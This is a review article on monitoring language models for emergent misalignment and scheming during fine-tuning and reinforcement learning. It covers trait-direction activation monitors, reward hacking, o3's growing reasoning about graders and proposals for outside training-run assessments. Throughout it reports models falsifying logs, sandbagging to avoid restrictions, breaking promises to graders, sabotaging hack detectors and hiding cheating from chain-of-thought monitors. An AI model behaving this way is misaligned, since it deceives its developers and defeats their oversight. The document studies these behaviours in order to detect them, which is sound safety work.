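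Turner and colleagues also found that misalignment can set in abruptly. *Emergent Misalignment* (Park, Chauhan and Liu, 2026), an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, describes these abrupt onsets as phase transitions during training, at which misalignment becomes entrenched. An abrupt transition leaves little time between the first bad answers and a thoroughly misaligned model, so a warning would have to come from something that changes before the transition.

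In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as evil. To find the vector for evil, researchers average the model's activations over its evil answers and over its helpful ones, and subtract one average from the other. They can then measure how far fine-tuning moves the model along that direction. OpenAI describes a related internal pattern that becomes more active when emergent misalignment appears. Its researchers could make a model more aligned by turning the pattern down, or less aligned by turning it up. This is good evidence that the pattern influences behaviour, but it doesn't show that the pattern changes before behaviour does.

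### Seven trait directions and 115 prompts

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from seven such directions and measured its lead time. The traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

They found each direction before fine-tuning began. They asked the original model 30 questions under each of ten system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. Five of the prompts told the model to show the trait and five told it to show the opposite. For harmlessness, one prompt told it to refuse harmful requests and another told it to disregard safety and ethics. This gave 150 activation vectors of each kind, all from one layer and from the last token before the model starts to answer. The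 direction for trait *t* is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

$$d_t = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\|\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}\|}$$

To choose the layer, the researchers added candidate directions to the model's activations and looked for a layer where this changed the answers strongly without making them incoherent.

At each checkpoint *k*, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations to get *h̄*⁽ᵏ⁾. The prompts cover technical, ethical, emotional and casual topics, and 15 of them press the model to agree with the user. None mentions the seven traits. The drift vector records how far the average has moved along each direction since the start of training:

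$$\Delta p^{(k)} = \frac{1}{\|\bar h^{(0)}\|}\Big(\Delta s_1^{(k)},\dots,\Delta s_7^{(k)}\Big), \qquad \Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t$$

If the average activation starts with a length of 20 and its component along the harmlessness direction falls from 3 to 2 by step 50, the harmlessness entry in the drift vector is (2 − 3)/20 = −0.05. Dividing by the original length matters because activations in one model can be about 80 times as large as in another.

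Unlike a crosscoder, the drift vector doesn't use later checkpoints, so a developer could compute it during a run. But the vector's seven numbers don't show on their own whether a model is dangerous. To interpret them, Nghiem and colleagues needed examples from runs whose behaviour they had already tested.

The study fine-tuned four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) with LoRA, using 1,000 examples per run and saving a checkpoint every ten steps. The calibration data came from four datasets: insecure code, a mostly benign set with some compliant answers to harmful requests, bad medical advice, and ordinary school mathematics. Training each model on each dataset with three random seeds gave 48 runs and 624 checkpoints.

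At each checkpoint, the model also answered each of 72 questions from Betley and colleagues' tests once, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The misalignment rate is the share of gradable answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The researchers called a checkpoint dangerous if this rate exceeded 6%, which means at least five misaligned answers if all 72 are gradable.

For each model, they then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the misalignment rate from the drift vector. The monitor raises an alert when the estimate exceeds 6%.

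### Results on new datasets

The researchers tested the monitor on 36 further runs with three unseen datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with evil associations. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of them (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Running behavioural tests only on flagged checkpoints would have reduced the number tested from 468 to 218.

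Nghiem and colleagues compared it with monitors that used other measurements, including a persona vector for evil that they rebuilt with the published method:

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
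| Seven main directions of drift in the calibration data | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| The main combination of the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| A small SAE | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

A developer who followed only the training loss would have missed almost half of the dangerous checkpoints, which supports the case for looking inside the model. The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general, because this one had only 256 entries, far fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 numbers in each activation vector, and was trained for a few seconds on a small sample. The researchers also applied it to the average of the 115 activation vectors, which can hide features that activate on only a few prompts. With a different regressor, the SAE's estimates ranked a dangerous checkpoint above a safe one 97.5% of the time, almost as often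 as the trait monitor's (98.9%). It still missed 41.9% of dangerous checkpoints at the 6% threshold, so part of its problem was the scale of its estimates rather than a lack of information.

The choice of directions matters. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. The full set of seven traits was not needed, since honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together did just as well, and honesty alone missed only 2.8%. The traits that mattered most also differed between models, so a falling honesty score is not proof that the model has become less honest in particular.

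The main combination of traits accounts for 78.6% of the variation in drift across the calibration runs. Runs usually move along it towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. But two Llama runs that had moved almost equally far along it gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time. Other differences between their drift vectors helped the full monitor tell them apart.

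The low error rates partly reflect the choice of regressor. Gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged 11.6% of safe ones, and a linear method had higher rates of both errors. The calibration data gave no strong reason to expect the random forest to do best. The test also contained many easy cases. Betley and colleagues had designed the number sequences to cause misalignment, but they didn't do so in these four models, and the runs that used them supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints. All five false positives came from the other 95 safe checkpoints, a false positive rate of 5.3% for that group.

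The new datasets were also partly familiar, since both of those that caused misalignment consist of bad advice, like the medical set used for calibration. When the researchers left the medical data out of calibration and tested on it instead, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. In another test, they kept every advice dataset out of calibration but added stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports. The monitor then missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 68% without the sports data.

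Without the sports data, the monitor was bound to fail for Qwen and Gemma. A random forest can only average the values it was fitted on, and neither model had a calibration checkpoint above 6%, so no estimate could exceed the threshold. The monitor needs examples of dangerous training from the same model, though they can be about a different subject.

### The matched benign control

Any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a monitor could score well just by detecting how much the model has changed. To test for this, Nghiem and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from the extreme sports data for each seed and fine-tuned each model on two sets of answers to them. One set was the original reckless stories, and the other was safety-conscious stories written by GPT-4o. The two sets may also differ in style, but they are much better matched than bad medical advice and school mathematics.

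By the end of training, models trained on the reckless stories had misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, while those trained on the safe stories had rates of at most 0.5%. This agrees with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice in various fields but not on good advice in the same fields.

The safe stories still moved the activations a long way. In Llama, the drift vector was 72% as long as it was after the reckless stories, but the estimated misalignment rate was only 21% as high. In Qwen, the figures were 65% and 39%. The monitor therefore responds to more than how far the activations moved. Across the 312 checkpoints, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

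The monitor did worse on Qwen than the pooled results suggest, missing four of the model's eight dangerous checkpoints. Qwen was only mildly misaligned here, and all six checkpoints the monitor missed across the four models had measured rates between 6% and 8.4%. Checkpoints in this range matter most for early detection, because a model passes through it as it starts to become misaligned.

### When the alert came

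In the main test, the misalignment rate crossed 6% in 24 of the 36 runs. The monitor's alert came before the crossing in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The mean lead time was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor as a low-compute screen, but not relying on it for consistent advance warning.

The monitor's errors at individual checkpoints show where the few early and late alerts came from. An early alert counts as a false positive until the measured rate catches up, and a late one means that the monitor missed at least one dangerous checkpoint. The published error counts and lead times fit only one pattern:

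| Model and dataset | Runs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, risky financial advice | 3 | 10 steps early |
| Qwen, risky financial advice | 1 | 20 steps early |
| Qwen, risky financial advice | 1 | 10 steps late |
| Gemma, subtly wrong professional advice | 3 | 10 steps late |

These eight runs account for all nine errors. All three Llama runs were early by the same amount, and all three Gemma runs were late by the same amount. This could mean that internal signs of misalignment appear sooner in Llama than in Gemma, but it could equally mean that the forest's estimates on these datasets are slightly too high for one model and slightly too low for the other.

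The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the forest learned to estimate the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint as the activations. If it did so perfectly, its estimate would cross 6% when the measured rate did, and every lead time would be zero. Any lead or lag comes from an error in the estimate or in the measured rate. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that activations reveal misalignment that is already present, but it doesn't test whether they also contain signs of misalignment that will appear 20 steps later. To test that, researchers would have to train the forest on the rate at a later checkpoint.

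There was also little time for an early alert, because on average only about four of the 13 checkpoints in a dangerous run were below the 6% limit. The 1.8% miss rate is based mostly on the other nine, many of which were well past the crossing. At the crossing, the monitor failed to raise an alert in four of 24 runs (17%).

Even the timing of the crossing is uncertain, because the behavioural test has only 72 questions. If all its answers are gradable, a model with a true misalignment rate of 8% has about a 31% chance of giving four or fewer misaligned answers, which would put it below the limit. A difference of one checkpoint between the alert and the measured crossing could easily be due to chance.

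### Where the monitor failed

Nghiem and colleagues also used the monitor outside the conditions they had calibrated it for. It could often still rank checkpoints, but the 6% threshold no longer worked.

In full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, the monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints, although it raised no false alarms and still ranked a dangerous checkpoint above a safe one 93% of the time. Lowering the alert threshold to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers chose that threshold knowing which checkpoints were dangerous, which a developer wouldn't know. The drift also reached its full size within ten steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, so a developer saving checkpoints every ten steps would have almost no chance of seeing it build up.

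Results on larger models varied widely. A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed no dangerous checkpoints in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the safe ones. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the same forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, while a linear regressor missed 34.5%. After recalibration on Qwen 14B's own runs, the forest missed 16.4%. A developer couldn't have known beforehand which of the two models the forest would work on, and a lack of alarms could mean either that the model is safe or that the calibration is wrong.

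The most serious failure came when the model was misaligned before fine-tuning started. The original monitor never raised an alert, at any threshold from 5% to 30%. This is probably because the drift vector measures change since the start of the run, so it is zero at the first checkpoint however misaligned the model is. Recalibration didn't solve the problem. When the limit for both danger and alerts was set anywhere from 5% to 15%, the recalibrated monitor flagged every safe checkpoint. A limit of 22% gave the best balance, with 21% of dangerous checkpoints missed and 10% of safe ones flagged, but at that limit a model that gave a misaligned answer one time in five counted as safe. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model would therefore need to test its behaviour before relying on drift.

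Longer runs caused a different problem because harmless drift accumulates. In a benign run of 626 steps, a monitor that used only the main combination of traits wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints. The researchers built a replacement that also used the training step and the average drift per step, and calibrated it with an additional long benign run. It caught every dangerous checkpoint in the long runs on financial advice and flagged at most 2.8% of the benign ones for any model. But its results were sensitive to the alert threshold, which was set at an estimated 50% probability of danger. Lowering the threshold to 40% raised Qwen's false positive rate from zero to 25%, and raising it to 60% made the monitor miss 26% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints.

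Even rewording the instructions used to find the trait directions affected the threshold. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all 70 of them, the share of dangerous checkpoints the monitor missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, although the ranking barely changed. Nghiem and colleagues advise recalibrating after such changes. They haven't tested the method on reinforcement learning, hidden backdoors or models that recognise when they are being evaluated.

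### Hallucination before malicious answers

Park and colleagues looked for warning signs in behaviour instead of activations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on about 10,000 medical or 7,400 mathematical examples, in normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions. They saved a checkpoint every two steps, which gave 210 to 281 checkpoints per run. GPT-4.1-mini scored answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (made-up facts) and for evil (an intention to harm or manipulate).

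In the misaligned medical runs, hallucination began rising at step 2. Malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16, and by step 20 they scored 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong one. *Emergent Misalignment* reports in its abstract that hallucination appears "approximately 18-22 checkpoints" before malicious traits, and the slides describe this gap as an opportunity to stop or correct the run.

The figure of 18 to 22 checkpoints can't be the time between the two onsets. With a checkpoint every two steps, steps 14 to 16 correspond to checkpoints 7 and 8, so nothing in the run could have come 18 checkpoints earlier. The figure can't be in steps either, because only 14 to 16 steps had passed. Based on the onsets on the slides, the lead was 12 to 14 steps, or six or seven checkpoints.

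Park and colleagues don't define the lead in the abstract or the slides. They might have measured it between the two peaks, since they place the peak for hallucination between checkpoints 10 and 30 and the peak for malicious answers between checkpoints 15 and 40. Those ranges allow a gap of about 20 checkpoints, but also much smaller ones. The distance between peaks doesn't measure warning time, though, because the strong medical run was already scoring 47 for evil by checkpoint 10, the earliest checkpoint in the range for the hallucination peak.

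A lead of 12 to 14 steps would still be longer than almost all the leads in the trait-space study, but it may only show that the model learned its training task first. Bad medical advice consists largely of false statements, so a model that has started to imitate it will state more falsehoods. In experiments with insecure code, Betley and colleagues' models also apparently learned the task before their misaligned answers diverged, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that 93% of task learning came before emergent misalignment on average, so stopping early can sometimes avoid it.

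If hallucination mainly tracks the training task, it will rise in many runs that never become malicious. This happened in the mathematical runs, where hallucination scores passed 60 while evil scores stayed below 0.75. The slides nevertheless place the onset of malicious answers in these runs at steps 160 to 186. The threshold for onset must therefore be very low, so it is hard to say how serious the behaviour was at steps 14 to 16 of the medical runs.

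The study covers one model, two subjects and six runs, and Park and colleagues didn't test whether acting on the warning would have prevented anything. For a developer fine-tuning a model on medical text, a sudden rise in made-up facts is a good reason to inspect the data, but it isn't yet a reliable sign that malicious behaviour will follow.

### How advance warning could be tested

The models in both studies may also be unusually easy to monitor. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. The fine-tuned models included versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and Nghiem and colleagues also used these models and datasets. The average change in activations on the first five tokens of unrelated web text revealed the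 subject of the fine-tuning. A GPT-5 agent with access to this information was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models.

The traces seem to come from training on examples that all have something in common, and they mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed in ordinary pretraining text. Commercial fine-tuning data is usually more varied than 1,000 pieces of bad financial advice, so any harmful part of it might leave a fainter trace. The trait-space study doesn't settle this, because its one deliberately mixed dataset was used for calibration rather than testing.

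Nghiem and colleagues have shown that reading activations, which takes little compute, can detect emergent misalignment at about the time it appears, in LoRA runs similar to those used for calibration. There is still no proof that activations can give advance warning. Park and colleagues found one behaviour that rises before another, but they didn't measure activations, and in mathematics the second behaviour hardly appeared. A proper test would train a monitor to predict the misalignment rate 10 or 20 steps ahead and compare its predictions with a simple forecast from past behaviour. It would need checkpoints every step or two, matched benign runs and many more questions. At a true rate of 6%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points with 72 answers and about 0.75 with 1,000.

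## Behaviour visible during training but not in the finished model

A checkpoint test that gives no advance warning can still be worth running if later training would remove the evidence. Suppose a model learns during reinforcement learning to behave well only when it expects someone to check, and safety training then teaches it to stop writing this down. A developer who tests only the finished model may see only good behaviour. This concern motivates *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), an Apollo Research post by Alex Meinke. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

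### The argument for testing intermediate checkpoints

Meinke is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want and conceals its intentions or abilities from them. He argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. His case for testing checkpoints depends on scheming being detectable at some point during training and much harder to detect by the end.

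Whether scheming would be visible early in training depends on how it arises. Meinke considers reinforcement learning on long tasks the most plausible route. On some of these tasks, a model with unwanted goals would lose reward by pursuing them openly, so it would learn to play along. He expects this to be difficult enough at first that the model would have to work through it in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Another possibility is that the model adopts a generally malicious character from its pretraining text. It would then misbehave openly in many situations before it learned which ones its developers watch. Meinke thinks scheming is unlikely to arise during pretraining, and doesn't expect anyone to be able to detect it if it did.

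Meinke thinks later training hides scheming by changing both a model's behaviour and its written reasoning. Training penalises the misbehaviour that developers catch, so the misbehaviour that remains is likely to be narrower and more cautious. A model also needs to write less about a strategy it has practised, and penalties for long answers encourage it to leave the reasoning out. Training for harmless answers may also change how the reasoning is worded. Meinke is less confident about these effects on reasoning than about those on behaviour.

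In the post's appendix, Meinke puts the chance that both premises hold at more than about 50%. He concedes that such testing would be unnecessary if interpretability became reliable enough to detect schemers directly. There are no confirmed cases of the persistent scheming he describes, so the premises can only be tested on related behaviours, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

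### Misalignment that begins with reward hacking

The strongest evidence that behaviour can be visible early in training comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They further trained a pretrained model on a mix of 99% ordinary pretraining data and 1% synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production runs, which they chose because these cheats worked there.

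Misalignment rose on all the researchers' evaluations when the model began to hack successfully more than 2% of the time. The model gave deceptive answers about its goals, cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. The researchers asked it to write classifiers that detect reward hacking, and these were only 65% as effective as the baseline. Misalignment didn't rise in control runs that penalised hacking, which suggests that learning to hack caused the rise, rather than reinforcement learning alone.

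The amount of hacking is still a poor measure of the danger. When the researchers added a line to the training prompts that presented hacking as acceptable, the model hacked more than 99% of the time, but its final misalignment was 75 to 90% lower. The synthetic documents also gave the model a head start, and the result may not generalise. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in 2026 on open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. It found consistent reward hacking, but misalignment in only some models and runs. The start of hacking is therefore a good reason to run broader tests on a checkpoint, though they may well find nothing.

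### What o3 learned about its graders

Better evidence about real training runs comes from o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied checkpoints from a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. They looked for metagaming, or reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model was given.

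On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming as a whole also rose on tests of ability. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length hardly changed.

This fits Meinke's expectation that a model writes out such reasoning while learning it, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many transcripts to recognise all of it. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was checking its work, so a search for terms chosen at the start of the run would have missed some cases. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of the malicious persona seen in emergent misalignment, and successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments.

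Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on the preferences of its grader, the automated process that scores its work. What the model writes about the grader doesn't show this. Its behaviour doesn't show it either as long as the grader rewards what developers want, because a model that cares only about the grader then behaves just like one that cares about the developers' intentions. The researchers therefore took four checkpoints from the same part of o3's training and gave copies of each opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on synthetic documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another on documents that swapped the two preferences.

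Both copies then attempted a coding task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and can finish only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of attempts in which they broke it:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition. An ordinary test would therefore have revealed the promise-breaking, but not how much it depended on the model's beliefs about the grader.

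The researchers also used harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They measured the gap between the two copies as

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where *R*₁ is how often the model uses a style when it believes that the grader prefers it and some other authority prefers the alternative, and *R*₂ is how often it does so when the preferences are reversed. This scale allows for the fact that a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On the same scale, the gap in broken promises grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one.

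Averaged over 14 coding tests, the style gap grew during training whenever the documents described a conflict between the grader and either users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. It changed much less when the conflict was between two of those three, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents in general. However, the increase was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

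The reward-seeking disposition grew stronger throughout this part of training and was easiest to detect at its end. Counting written remarks about graders would have missed this change. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found such remarks in 30 to 32% of transcripts at the two checkpoints they compared. The study therefore supports testing checkpoints from before safety training, but not the idea that the earliest signs are the clearest.

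### Exploits that begin without explicit reasoning

An experiment by EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, also gives reason to doubt that a model first reasons openly about a new form of misbehaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding solutions that exploited deliberate flaws in the programs checking them. They saved 15 checkpoints at roughly logarithmic intervals, which gave the most detail early on, when exploits were rare. Their main evaluation used eight of these, from step 1 to step 282. In a separate series of measurements, the share of attempts containing an exploit rose from about 0.03% at step 1 to 1.1% at step 25 and 61% at step 228.

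The researchers searched the model's reasoning in successful exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". The share of exploits whose reasoning contained no such word fell from 62.5% (of 56) at step 15 to 16.7% (of 192) at step 44. Early exploits looked accidental, and the model began to reason openly about them only later. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have missed most of the early cases. The researchers caught them by running each solution through a second checker that didn't have the flaw.

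The result weakens Meinke's premise but does not refute it, because the model was trained by supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, it would have had to discover the exploits itself, perhaps by reasoning.

EleutherAI also tried to detect exploits before they were common enough to observe. The researchers trained a second copy of the model to exploit the flaws, had it write out its reasoning, and used the first few words to start the original model's reasoning. If the original model went on to produce an exploit, they weighted that result by how likely it was to have written those words unaided:

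$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here *E*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* produced an exploit and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability of the opening words *y*ᵢ under the original model, and *q* is their probability under the second copy. If the second copy writes an opening once in 100 attempts and the original would write it once in 100,000, each exploit that follows that opening counts as 0.001.

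Before step 25, these estimates were hundreds to about 100,000 times too low, because most exploits at that stage didn't begin with reasoning about exploits. The trend in the estimates was more useful. After three checkpoints, its slope perfectly separated the six types of exploit whose rate later passed 10% from ten cases in which it didn't. But eight of those ten cases came from models that had never been trained on exploits, so the test mostly showed which models had been. The researchers also say the tested types of exploit were absent from the training data, yet their training settings list the 611 test problems as the training set, so it is unclear how well the method would work on exploits the model hadn't seen.

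### How later training changed the evidence

Later training can hide a problem from some tests, as MacDiarmid and colleagues found. After standard safety training, their misaligned models behaved well in chat-like evaluations but kept up to 70% of their earlier misalignment on agentic tasks, in which a model acts through tools over many steps. A developer who tested the finished model only in conversations would have missed this misalignment, although agentic tests still revealed it. Safety training that included agentic prompts removed the misalignment these tests could measure.

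For o3, Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a late checkpoint from before safety training with the released model. The share of samples with metagaming changed very differently in three tests:

| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model falsifies a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Whether it claims to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
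| Whether it deliberately does badly on a test to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Only the log test shows the pattern Meinke predicts. Misaligned actions in that test also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest or learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. In the test of deliberate underperformance, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, so the problem was easier to see in the finished model than at the earlier checkpoint.

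*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) shows that training can remove written evidence of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. In one experiment, a model could succeed only by cheating, and the researchers penalised any mention of the cheating in its final output but not in its reasoning. The share of cases in which the reasoning revealed the cheating fell from about 80% to 10%, but the model still succeeded more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the process Meinke fears can happen, though it comes from a small experiment designed to produce it. Together, the results support testing earlier checkpoints as well as the finished model, but they don't show that a hidden disposition will usually have been visible earlier.

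### Searching rollouts for unexpected changes

All of these studies looked for behaviours the researchers already had in mind. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find changes without specifying them in advance. They used reinforcement learning to train the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and often betray each other. Two runs of 25 steps each, with 128 games per step, produced 6,400 rollouts. The main analysis used 900 of them, all from the run in which the model improved.

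The researchers had a separate Gemma model from Google read the rollouts, and used an existing SAE with about 262,000 features to describe Gemma's activations rather than the player's. Gemma and the SAE stayed the same throughout, so the researchers didn't have to match features between checkpoints. They also didn't need the player's weights, but they could detect only what the player wrote.

For each feature, the researchers measured how strongly its activity in the player's text correlated with the training step. A language model then described the most promising features and grouped similar ones. The groups included playing the role of Napoleon, using royal titles, and switching languages mid-conversation. They also found message spamming, a form of reward hacking. The reward included 0.02 for each message sent while players were moving their pieces, so 50 messages earned as much as the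 basic reward for capturing a territory that counts towards victory.

To check the groups, Yan and colleagues gave language models one passage from the first five steps and one from the last five and asked which came later. Describing the change to the models significantly improved their accuracy for 26 of 29 groups, but for only 9 of 20 individual features. The passages sometimes came from places where the feature was known to be active, which made the task easier than searching a whole run. People benefited less, and in a separate study the researchers found that even features that seemed interesting and helpful could be worse than useless to human users.

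The method is poorly suited to detecting behaviours that appear and then disappear during training. It ranks features by how consistently they rise or fall over the run, so a feature that became common halfway through and then vanished could have a correlation close to zero. A developer would have to compare neighbouring stages of the run to find it.

### When a passing fault matters

A fault that disappears before release may not matter. Meinke accepts this objection for faults whose absence is easy to verify, such as a checkpoint's frequent use of slurs. If tests show that the finished model no longer uses them, its history is irrelevant to its safety. The same is true of most of what the Diplomacy study found, since a developer who objects to Napoleon can check whether he still appears in the final model's output.

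The argument for testing earlier checkpoints applies only when good behaviour at the end of training is weak evidence, as it is for a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Even then, an alarming result from an earlier checkpoint only gives testers a specific possibility to investigate, because the finished model may not have the same disposition. In o3's case, they could test whether the model still avoids falsifying logs when it believes that the grader rewards falsification.

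Scheming might also never be visible, and Apollo Research concedes that testing checkpoints wouldn't help in that case. There is already some evidence that models' written reasoning is incomplete during training. Højmark and colleagues cite a result from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, its published report on the model's testing. Monitoring the model's activations revealed signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Internal measurements can therefore reveal some of what the text omits, but nobody knows how much they miss.

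An artificial test may also not resemble the tasks on which the model trained. If a checkpoint schemes in a test, it can scheme under those conditions, but training may never have rewarded it for scheming. Repeated rewards would be more worrying, because each one would strengthen the habit. Checking whether training rewarded scheming requires access to the training data, which is why Apollo proposes more than checkpoint tests.

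### Three kinds of training-run assessment

Apollo uses the term training-run assessment for a detailed examination of the training that follows pretraining. It proposes three kinds, which different outside organisations might carry out.

In a checkpoint test, evaluators see only the model's responses at intermediate checkpoints, including its full chains of thought. They can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or they can work with the checkpoints directly and follow up on surprising answers. They would look mainly for signs that the model is pretending during training, seeking power or pursuing long-term goals. Competitors could use large numbers of chains of thought to train their own models, so Apollo suggests doing the work on the developer's computers and limiting how much data can leave them.

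A data inspection covers the fine-tuning examples, the reinforcement learning environments and their scoring rules, and the rollouts. It could show whether the model schemed on real training tasks, and why. The cause matters because a single bad dataset is probably easier to fix than a pressure spread across hundreds of environments. This information is much more sensitive, and some of it is short enough that an evaluator would remember it after the inspection. Apollo therefore suggests starting with an old run, or with only the data used between two nearby checkpoints that behave very differently. Evaluators could also write grading prompts for the developer to run on the data, and receive only the scores.

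For a process review, the developer would record every change it made during the run and what prompted each one. Reviewers would need this record because repeated correction can select for models that only look better. Apollo thinks a partly redacted log would be easier to share than training data. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this correction is acceptable.

Apollo Research wants outsiders involved because developers have little commercial reason to look for a problem that doesn't affect the product, and because the public can't check claims that rest on confidential data. Outside evaluators could also apply what they learn from one developer's runs to another's. These arguments are reasonable, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it plans to do such assessments itself.

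### Assessments so far

There seems to be no published example of an outside organisation assessing a training run while it was in progress. The o3 study by Højmark and colleagues comes closest, but Apollo and OpenAI staff carried it out together and tested the four checkpoints long after the run had ended.

Højmark and colleagues summarise several examples from Anthropic's 2026 system cards of the developer examining its own training runs. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to it. Using linear probes on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model's activations distinguished training environments that were easier to hack from harder ones. This distinction grew during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. Pushing the activations away from the direction that represented the grader changed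 the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the model was using this information.

Developers already commonly test for dangerous abilities in versions of a model that will never be released. They often test a model before adding safeguards, because a model that can't help with a dangerous task even without safeguards gives stronger assurance than one that merely refuses.

The nearest thing to an outside process review is *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had discovered that it accidentally let some graders read its models' chains of thought during training, which could have taught the models to leave out anything a grader disliked. The affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos,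 Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably hadn't made the reasoning much less informative. The graders' access to it had no easily measured effect on their scores, and a general measure of how well the reasoning reveals behaviour stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or similar warning signs.

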